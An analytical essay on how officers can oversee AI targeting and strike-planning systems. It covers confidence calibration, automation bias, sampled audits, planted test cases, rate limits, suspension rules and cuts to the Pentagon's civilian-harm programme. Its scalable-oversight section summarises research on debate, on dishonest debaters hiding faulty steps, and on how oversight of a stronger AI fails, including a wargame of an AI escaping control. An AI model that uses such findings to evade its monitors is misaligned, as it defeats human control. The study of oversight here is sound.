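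A more accurate machine may not report its confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading language models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best at stating how likely it was to be right. Newer models were not always better at this than older ones. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and others in which confidence became less reliable on unfamiliar data, even where accuracy partly held up. *CALIBER* (2026) presents a training method that made confidence more reliable on some unfamiliar tests, but describes the problem as still challenging. A targeting system could therefore keep most of its accuracy in a new theatre while its confidence levels became misleading, and the officer would have no obvious sign of the change.

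### Giving people only the uncertain cases

If people help most when the machine is unsure, the machine could decide the other cases by itself. This is one form of adjustable autonomy, in which a person, the machine or a rule changes how much the machine does alone.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on a task where the machine was clearly better. An AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models and was right on 87.7%, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the valid runs gave the same answer. They then gave people the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. Using people's answers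 for the 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

People's performance also depended on what the screen showed. When it showed the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, people relied on the AI too much. When it showed only search results and quotations from web pages, they did better where the AI had been right and no worse where it had been wrong. This version raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

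In this test, weaker judges improved on a stronger machine's results, but they judged only 15% of the cases. By subtraction, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that nobody reviewed. If an enemy could make a targeting system confidently wrong, an officer using this method would never review those errors. The test also somewhat favored the method, because the AI's confidence was quite accurate, several people voted on each sentence, and the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences.

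After more practice, people working alone reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and the web evidence no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate on the uncertain sentences than they were without help. A force that found a good display for new officers would have to test it again once those officers had some experience.

A person who changes a machine's level of autonomy needs to know when to change it and what the change will do. The tactical director in the second Patriot accident may not have known what effect his order would have when he ordered launchers to be ready. Busy operators may also hand more work to the machine when they have the least time to watch it.

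Designers try to make machines easier to check through observability, predictability and directability: people should be able to see what a machine is doing, anticipate what it will do next and redirect it. A better machine can easily be less predictable, since an officer wants a planner partly for ideas she wouldn't have had. Seeing a plan in advance isn't enough either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced programmers who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Directability remains more useful, because an officer can order the planner to keep aircraft 20 miles from a border without knowing how to find the best route. Her order may make the plan worse in other ways, but it lets her enforce a limit that matters to her.

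### Answering first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. For example, a person may have to give their own answer before seeing the machine's recommendation, wait for the recommendation, or explain why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and pauses during diagnosis to interrupt hasty thinking.

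According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks that call for a single decision. Kahn and colleagues also had West Point cadets answer first, and the cadets seldom followed wrong advice. But in another experiment cited by *AI Watchdog*, three such measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

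These measures can also make people reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the measures reduced people's reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. That trade-off gets worse as the machine improves. People also tended to perform best under the conditions they liked least, so a busy staff would probably look for ways to avoid the measures.

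Thinking first also takes time, as it did in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. For a strike plan, it could take the 19 minutes that people needed to write one in the Air Force trial, and operators would then lose the time the software saves.

Even if the officer has enough time to answer first, doing so shows her only where she and the machine disagree, and in the radar example she was wrong in most of those cases. She might also defend her answer more stubbornly once she has committed to it. She could instead commit to a few checks by writing down, before she opens the plan, which friendly units it must avoid and what the weather is. This takes a minute or less and doesn't require her to plan better than the software.

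### Watching each other's work

In a good human crew, members watch each other's work, point out mistakes and take over tasks when someone is overloaded. Concepts for human-machine teaming include the same practice, often called mutual monitoring and backup. It works between people who can recognise each other's errors, as a co-pilot can when the captain forgets to lower the landing gear.

When the machine is more competent than the officer using it, the monitoring may work in only one direction. The software could detect that she has typed the wrong coordinates or hasn't responded to an alert, and its greater skill would help it do so. She would be much less able to notice its mistakes. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, writes for the Modern War Institute that armed forces will rarely pair an AI system with someone expert enough to audit its output.

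Backup has the same difficulty. The officer may not know that she needs to step in if the planner keeps producing plausible but faulty plans. If it fails completely, she will know to take over, but her staff may have lost the skill to do its work well.

She can still monitor the machine's condition, which takes less skill than monitoring its judgement. A failed data link, a sensor that has stopped reporting or a map that is six hours old can be obvious to someone who couldn't have written the plan, if the screen shows them. The USS Gettysburg's crew needed this kind of warning about their identification equipment.

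### Training on known failures

An officer who knows how a system tends to fail has some idea where to look for its errors. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone if the people have learned the strengths and weaknesses of both. CSET recommends that operators train on a system's capabilities and limitations, that those involved in lethal operations pass qualifying exams, and that units recertify regularly, but it doesn't test whether these measures improve operators' decisions. The Army's use of the 2003 shootdowns in Patriot training is a similar measure.

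This kind of training could work even when the machine is much more competent than its operator. In the second Air Force sprint, at least two-thirds of one tool's invalid recommendations shared a cause. If that cause left a visible sign, such as an infrared weapon recommended for a cloudy day, an officer could learn to reject those recommendations without rejecting any good ones. Doing so would remove as many errors as the programmers' fix.

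But once the programmers have made the fix, she has nothing left to catch, and her training may make her suspicious of recommendations that are now sound. The training is most useful between the discovery of a fault and its repair, or for faults that people can recognise but programmers can't easily describe in code. It doesn't help with failures that nobody has discovered. Explanations may be more useful for finding those than for approving individual recommendations. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a hospital model that treated a priest's visit as a strong predictor of death. Researchers noticed this when they looked more closely at how the model worked, which they could do without a patient waiting.

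### Supplying what the machine lacks

Advocates of teaming have a good reply to much of this. The officer only has to add what the machine lacks, such as the commander's intent, the local situation or something that changed an hour ago. She doesn't have to judge the whole plan, so her planning ability matters much less. CSET makes a related point that, in intelligence, traditional methods that draw on a richer understanding of context can be more valuable when data about war are scarce.

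*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on questions where an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped them only when the AI was right. Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the AI's answers, did not produce the same imbalance. This offers some support for asking the officer where an allied battalion is rather than whether the plan is good.

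The reply is most convincing about intent. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. A commander who wants to spare a bridge for his own advance knows this better than the planning software does, however good it is. But the officer at the screen may know the commander's intent only from the same written order that the software has processed.

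The vehicle experiment is a fairly direct test of whether a fuller display helps people correct a machine that lacks facts they have. The software sometimes left out a factor that was visible on the students' map, and the fuller display showed the omission. The students still rejected wrong recommendations no more often than with the basic display. They were working quickly and already caught most errors without the extra information, so officers with more time might do better.

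Checking a plan is harder when the machine has more context than the officer. Suppose she heard an hour ago that an allied unit had moved into the target area, so she rejects the planner's proposal to strike there. But ten minutes ago the planner received a position report showing that the unit had left. Her override is mistaken, and an enemy launcher escapes. She cannot tell this case from one in which nobody had told the planner that the unit was there.

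She may still be right to hold the strike until she knows whether the unit is still there. If hitting the unit would be ten times as bad as missing the launcher, she should hold if the chance that it is there is greater than one in 11. A better system would show her the unit's last reported position and the time of the report. If the report is newer than hers and she has no reason to doubt it, she can approve the strike. If the planner has no record of the move, she can enter it and ask for another plan. Either way, she doesn't have to judge the rest of the plan.

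She still has to know which fact to look up. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that many measures against over-reliance assume people are aware of their own limits. She would also need to know the machine's limits. As the planner receives more reports, she will less often know something it doesn't, and she will have more to search through to find out whether she does.

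## Oversight that does not require judging each recommendation

An officer who can't tell whether tonight's plan is sound can still forbid any plan that involves crossing a certain border. She can ask specialists to review a sample of last month's plans, or stop using the planner if it keeps choosing the wrong buildings. She doesn't need to plan better than the software to do any of this, but she does need reliable information about what it did and what happened afterwards, which is often hard to get in a war.

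### Limits set in advance

A commander can restrict where a system may strike, what types of target it may attack, how long its permission lasts and how many engagements it may carry out in an hour. Limits on area, time and number are the easiest to enforce, because a simple program with a map, a clock and a counter can block a strike without evaluating the target. A limit on target types is weaker because it usually relies on the machine's own classification, which can be wrong, as when Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile.

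Limiting the rate of engagement reduces the number of errors a machine makes before anyone notices a fault, though it doesn't make the machine more accurate. Suppose a software update makes one strike in ten hit the wrong target, and the staff take three hours to notice. The machine would hit 12 wrong targets at 40 strikes an hour, but only one or two at five an hour. The drawback is that the lower rate also means 35 fewer strikes an hour when the software works properly.

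Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the main place to control a system is in its design. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and an operator sees a white van that may hold explosives or a family. Santoro wants doctrine and rules of engagement to settle beforehand how to weigh the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing civilians, because tired and frightened operators will do so inconsistently. He adds that if cues such as the van's movements are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can in principle build them into a model. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing individual strikes.

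Santoro is right that the balance between the two errors is better set in advance. That balance is the ratio in the cost-weighted veto, and two officers on the same shift shouldn't use different ratios. His point about cues is less convincing, because a developer would need records of many vans whose contents somebody later established. But watching for systemic failure does require less of an operator than judging a strike. If the software normally proposes about ten targets a day in a district and suddenly proposes 60, she can ask why without assessing any of them.

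The usual objection is that nobody can foresee every situation. Santoro replies that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, a single operator under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. This is a good answer if the operator has to guess what is in the van, but it leaves out her option of holding fire because she doesn't recognise the situation. Designers can partly copy that option by forbidding whatever the rules don't expressly allow.

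Actions that fall within the limits can still be bad ideas, and these are harder to prevent. War on the Rocks describes a lawful strike on an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire and whose compound is near a site of great cultural importance. In UK targeting doctrine, the legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser on whether it should. No limit on area or target type would reliably stop this strike, but someone who knows about the talks could put the compound on a no-strike list. People with information the machine lacks therefore need to update the limits constantly.

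An enemy can also learn the limits. If a system never fires within 500 metres of a hospital, the enemy will park its launchers there. If it may fire only 10 interceptors an hour, the enemy will send 20 drones. Rate limits therefore suit strike planning better than air defence.

Commanders mostly have to write these limits themselves. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) reports for CNN that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI. A commander who sets a limit can usually relax it, and will be most tempted to do so when the battle is going badly.

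Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds is enough time to press a stop button but very little time to check anything. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had seven or ten seconds just to recognise an aircraft's silhouette.

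Moving control to the design stage also moves some of the responsibility there. Santoro would extend the military's distinction between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to the people who build, buy, test and deploy a system. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed the protocols.

### Testing and sampled audit

Auditors can estimate how often a machine is wrong by reviewing a random sample of its output. If the machine errs at rate *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 59 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If auditors examine 300 random cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

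| Error rate | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding one error doesn't show that a machine is bad. A 99% accurate machine has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 59 cases, so auditors need larger samples to tell a good machine from a mediocre one. They also need to recognise errors. If a machine has a 5% error rate and auditors miss half its errors, they need 119 cases instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding one.

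An audit's main advantage is that it gives people more time for each case. Reviewing 10,000 recommendations for a minute each takes about 167 hours. Auditors could instead spend half an hour on each of 300, which takes 150 hours. This largely closes a speed gap, and it can narrow the other gaps if the auditors consult specialists or wait for photographs taken after the machine made its recommendation.

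The internal check of Lavender that Israeli officers described to journalists was an audit of this kind. If it covered 300 random cases and found 90% of them correct, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to act on. People still have to decide what error rate is acceptable. If the officers' account is right, the military kept using the list after learning that roughly one name in ten was wrong.

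Auditors need to know the right answer, which can be very hard to establish after a strike. No force could investigate 300 strikes as thoroughly as the US military investigated a 2023 strike in Syria. That strike killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, whom American forces had mistaken for an al-Qaeda target. According to CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, investigators visited sites in three countries and interviewed more than 40 witnesses. ABC News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer* adds that they finished in November but the command published nothing until months later.

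The investigators also concluded that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict and with Pentagon policy. An audit that counted only violations would not have counted the strike as an error, even though it killed the wrong man. To measure a machine's accuracy, auditors have to count wrong identifications even when no one broke a rule.

Auditing recommendations before anyone acts on them would let a force learn that a supposed launcher is a water tanker without killing anyone. A staff could pick targets at random, keep a camera on each for several hours and compare the footage with the machine's label. This works for identification but not for whole plans, because nobody can observe the result of a plan that wasn't carried out. The staff would also need to sample places where the machine found nothing, since an audit of its recommendations can't reveal the targets it missed.

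The result applies only to the conditions the sample came from, so three hundred clean cases from a desert in January are weak evidence of how the system will perform in a city in March. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require developers to document a system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses before they win a contract. The documentation would help a commander see when she was using the system somewhere it had not been tested, provided it was accurate and she had read it.

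The statistics are even less reliable against an enemy, because the formula assumes that cases arrive at random and an enemy can choose them. KataGo would have scored very well over hundreds of ordinary Go games, and those games probably wouldn't have revealed its trouble with rings of stones. Before deployment, testers therefore need to attack the machine as an enemy would, as well as sample its normal work. If they find no weakness, that result still doesn't measure the risk that an enemy will find one.

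### Planted test cases

Airport screeners have a similar problem to the officer's, because almost every bag is harmless. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Many airports deal with this through threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether he caught it. In a 2007 follow-up study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep their miss rate down afterwards, when targets were rare again and they got no feedback.

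In the 2007 study, people who rarely saw a target became less willing to report one, but no worse at telling targets from harmless objects. The practice restored their willingness. At an airport, a false alarm means spending a few minutes unpacking a suitcase. But if practice made an officer more willing to object to a 99% accurate machine, it could easily do more harm than good.

Planted cases can also mislead her about how often the machine errs. If she reviews 20 recommendations a week and 1% of them are wrong, adding one faulty plan a week raises the share of wrong plans she sees to nearly 6%. At that rate, an objection makes sense if her evidence is about 16 times as likely to appear with a bad plan as with a good one, but for the real plans it should still be 99 times as likely. Planting errors is therefore safest where an objection only sends the plan back for a second look.

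Planted cases measure the officer's judgement, even if they don't improve it. The ten or so real errors she meets in a year are too few to show whether her catch rate has fallen. With 50 planted errors a year, an officer whose catch rate is still 50% has only about a one in 300 chance of catching 15 or fewer, so a commander could detect a fall from 50% to 30% fairly reliably. He could also measure how often she wrongly overrides the machine by planting plans that specialists have already confirmed as sound.

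According to press reports in 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners had been working with projected images for years by then. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint with real objects, which is much harder than a test with an image on a screen and closer to a real attack.

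In military use, the software must reliably withdraw a planted plan the moment the operator approves it. The organisers can plant only faults they have thought of. Operators may also recognise the planted cases, or resent them in the middle of a battle, and tests in quiet periods won't show how operators perform in busy ones.

The same technique can test equipment. If a known friendly aircraft had flown past the USS Gettysburg each morning and someone had checked how it appeared on the screen, the crew could have discovered that their identification equipment had failed. The check would have required no skill at judging radar tracks.

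### Machines that check machines

A second program can review every recommendation in the time a person takes to open one. Suppose a planner produces 30 invalid plans in every 1,000, and an independent checker catches 80% of them, so six get through. But if 20 of the 30 share a cause, such as a wrong missile range in a database that both programs use, the checker will miss all 20. If it catches eight of the other ten, 22 invalid plans will get through.

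Buying the checker from another company may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. So as planners and checkers improve, they may become worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

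A simpler checker can be more useful because it fails differently. An ordinary program can add up the fuel, check each weapon against the weather and look up every target on the no-strike list. It can't detect a bad tactical idea, but a persuasive explanation won't stop it from flagging a fuel shortage. It depends on correct data, so someone has to check periodically that the no-strike list and the weapons tables are accurate.

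An article in *War on the Rocks* goes further and suggests using AI as a live "red team" that continually challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article estimates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, and the red team could work at that speed. The proposal has not been tested. It would help when the officer can check an objection herself, such as when the red team points to a school in a recent photograph. It would help less when the red team disputes the planning system's forecast of what the enemy will do, because she would have no better way to judge the objection than the forecast.

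### Debate before a weaker judge

Researchers in scalable oversight study how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable AI. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, so that the judge could pick the right answer even if she couldn't have found it herself.

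The first large experiments gave this some support. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and quote passages, which software marked as genuine. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

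Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, with weaker models standing in for human judges. Debate did better than having one model argue for an answer the researchers had assigned. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, the results were mixed.

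Debate seems to help the officer if the knowledge she lacks is something the debaters can quote, such as a sensor log or a position report. It is less promising if she has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. Barnes and Christiano described a related problem in 2020, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long that its honest opponent can't find the faulty step, despite knowing the conclusion is false.

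In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly oversight fails as the gap in capability grows. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and scored both with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about 10 of every 11 games, counting a draw as half a win. Each side's skill at a particular contest rose with its general ability, but only between a floor, below which it was incompetent at the task, and a ceiling, above which more ability no longer helped.

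They fitted this model to four contests between language models. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer if it passes. With a total gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding flaws planted in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

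The wargame models an AI system trying to escape control, so the 9.4% figure does not predict outcomes in air operations. In all four contests the stronger side was also trying to win, whereas a strike planner that miscalculates fuel isn't trying to deceive anyone. The results are more relevant to a planner that has its own aims or that an enemy has tampered with. The large difference between debate and the other contests also suggests that the form of oversight matters a great deal, even when the gap in ability is the same.

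Even with the help of debate, a judge who is right 88% of the time would lower the accuracy of a planner that is right 97% of the time if her verdict replaced its recommendation. If both debaters rely on the same corrupted position report, the debate won't reveal the error. The judge also doesn't have the minutes it takes to read the arguments. Debate is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether a district is safe enough for automated targeting or whether a pattern of complaints points to a fault in the software.

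### Authority to suspend

Suspending a system requires evidence that it is doing harm, and people who know nothing about planning can provide that evidence. A doctor, for example, can report that a strike hit a clinic. The strike group's lawyer had such evidence when the USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets, but no one gave an order based on it. A force that wants to use such evidence has to decide beforehand who may stop the system, and that person should not be the commander whose results depend on the system.

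A rule written in advance makes the decision to suspend a planner easier to make and defend. For example, a force might suspend a planner on its eighth error in 300 audited cases. A planner that is 99% accurate would reach that limit about 1% of the time, while one that had fallen to 95% would reach it about 98% of the time. The officer applying the rule has to count errors but doesn't have to decide whether any particular strike was reasonable.

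The rule does not protect people the system harms before the count reaches eight. At a thousand strikes a day, a planner with a 5% error rate would produce about 50 wrong strikes on the first day, long before an audit could finish. If the force instead allowed only 20 strikes a day for the first two weeks and audited all of them, the same planner would produce about 14 wrong strikes over that period. Auditing the recommendations before anyone fired could prevent many of those too.

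Suspending the planner can also cause harm, because troops who relied on it may lose its protection and a staff that has stopped writing plans may be slow to start again. When the US Air Force restricted Patriot batteries in 2003, it could not have known that Iraq would launch no more ballistic missiles. A suspension limited to one district or one type of target would often be enough, and would give an enemy less to gain from faking evidence of harm to get a good system switched off.

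### Whether the feedback exists

Auditing past strikes and deciding whether to suspend a system both require finding out what the strikes hit. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to do this better, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. It called for staff at each command to assess reports of civilian harm, and a shared database to record the reports in a standard form. The plan covers all strikes, whether or not AI played a part.

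The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined the plan's progress between October 2024 and September 2025 and published its findings in May 2026. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's objectives and partly completed the other four, and the database was on track to open that October. Then the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed major cuts. The Secretary of Defense had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for the database and for instructors who taught staff to challenge mistaken target identifications. The steering committee hadn't met since December 2024, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other work. By the end of the plan's final year, the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives.

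The department's policy chief disputed part of this, replying that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed the required official and its civilian protection centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general listed its recommendations as unresolved, answering that the law also gives that official and the centre specific tasks. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the review was a "whitewash".

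Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* says that 10% of the original staff remain, and that CENTCOM's team went from about ten people to one during a war with thousands of strikes in Iran. A staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for such programmes, wrote the article, but ProPublica's *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts* also reports a cut of about 90%, based on current and former personnel.

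The effect showed in testimony from CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Bradley Cooper. According to *Just Security*, a senator asked him whether his command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, and he said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports, and that only the one about the school in Minab matched an American strike. He may be right, but his command once needed more than 40 witnesses and visits to three countries to establish the facts of a single strike, and it could not have investigated nearly 40 that thoroughly in a weekend.

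Even a confirmed error may not be traceable to a particular machine. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When *Airwars* and *The Independent* asked about AI, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, nobody can calculate the system's error rate from real operations, and a rule that suspends it on the eighth error would never take effect.

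The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on the question on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Their testimony is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can't find out than of what the military knows.

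In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to determine afterwards whether a person exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to consider not only how autonomous a system is but also what happens when it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. He added that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation.

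Some of that difficulty is avoidable. Nobody can yet fully explain a neural network's output, but a force can record which version of the software ran, what data it received, what it recommended, what the officer saw and how long she looked at it. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* predicts that AI will help investigators collect and preserve evidence but also make the evidence harder to assess. A log would not establish who was in the building, but combined with an investigation on the ground, it could show whether the error began with the software, old data or a person, and therefore what the force should suspend.
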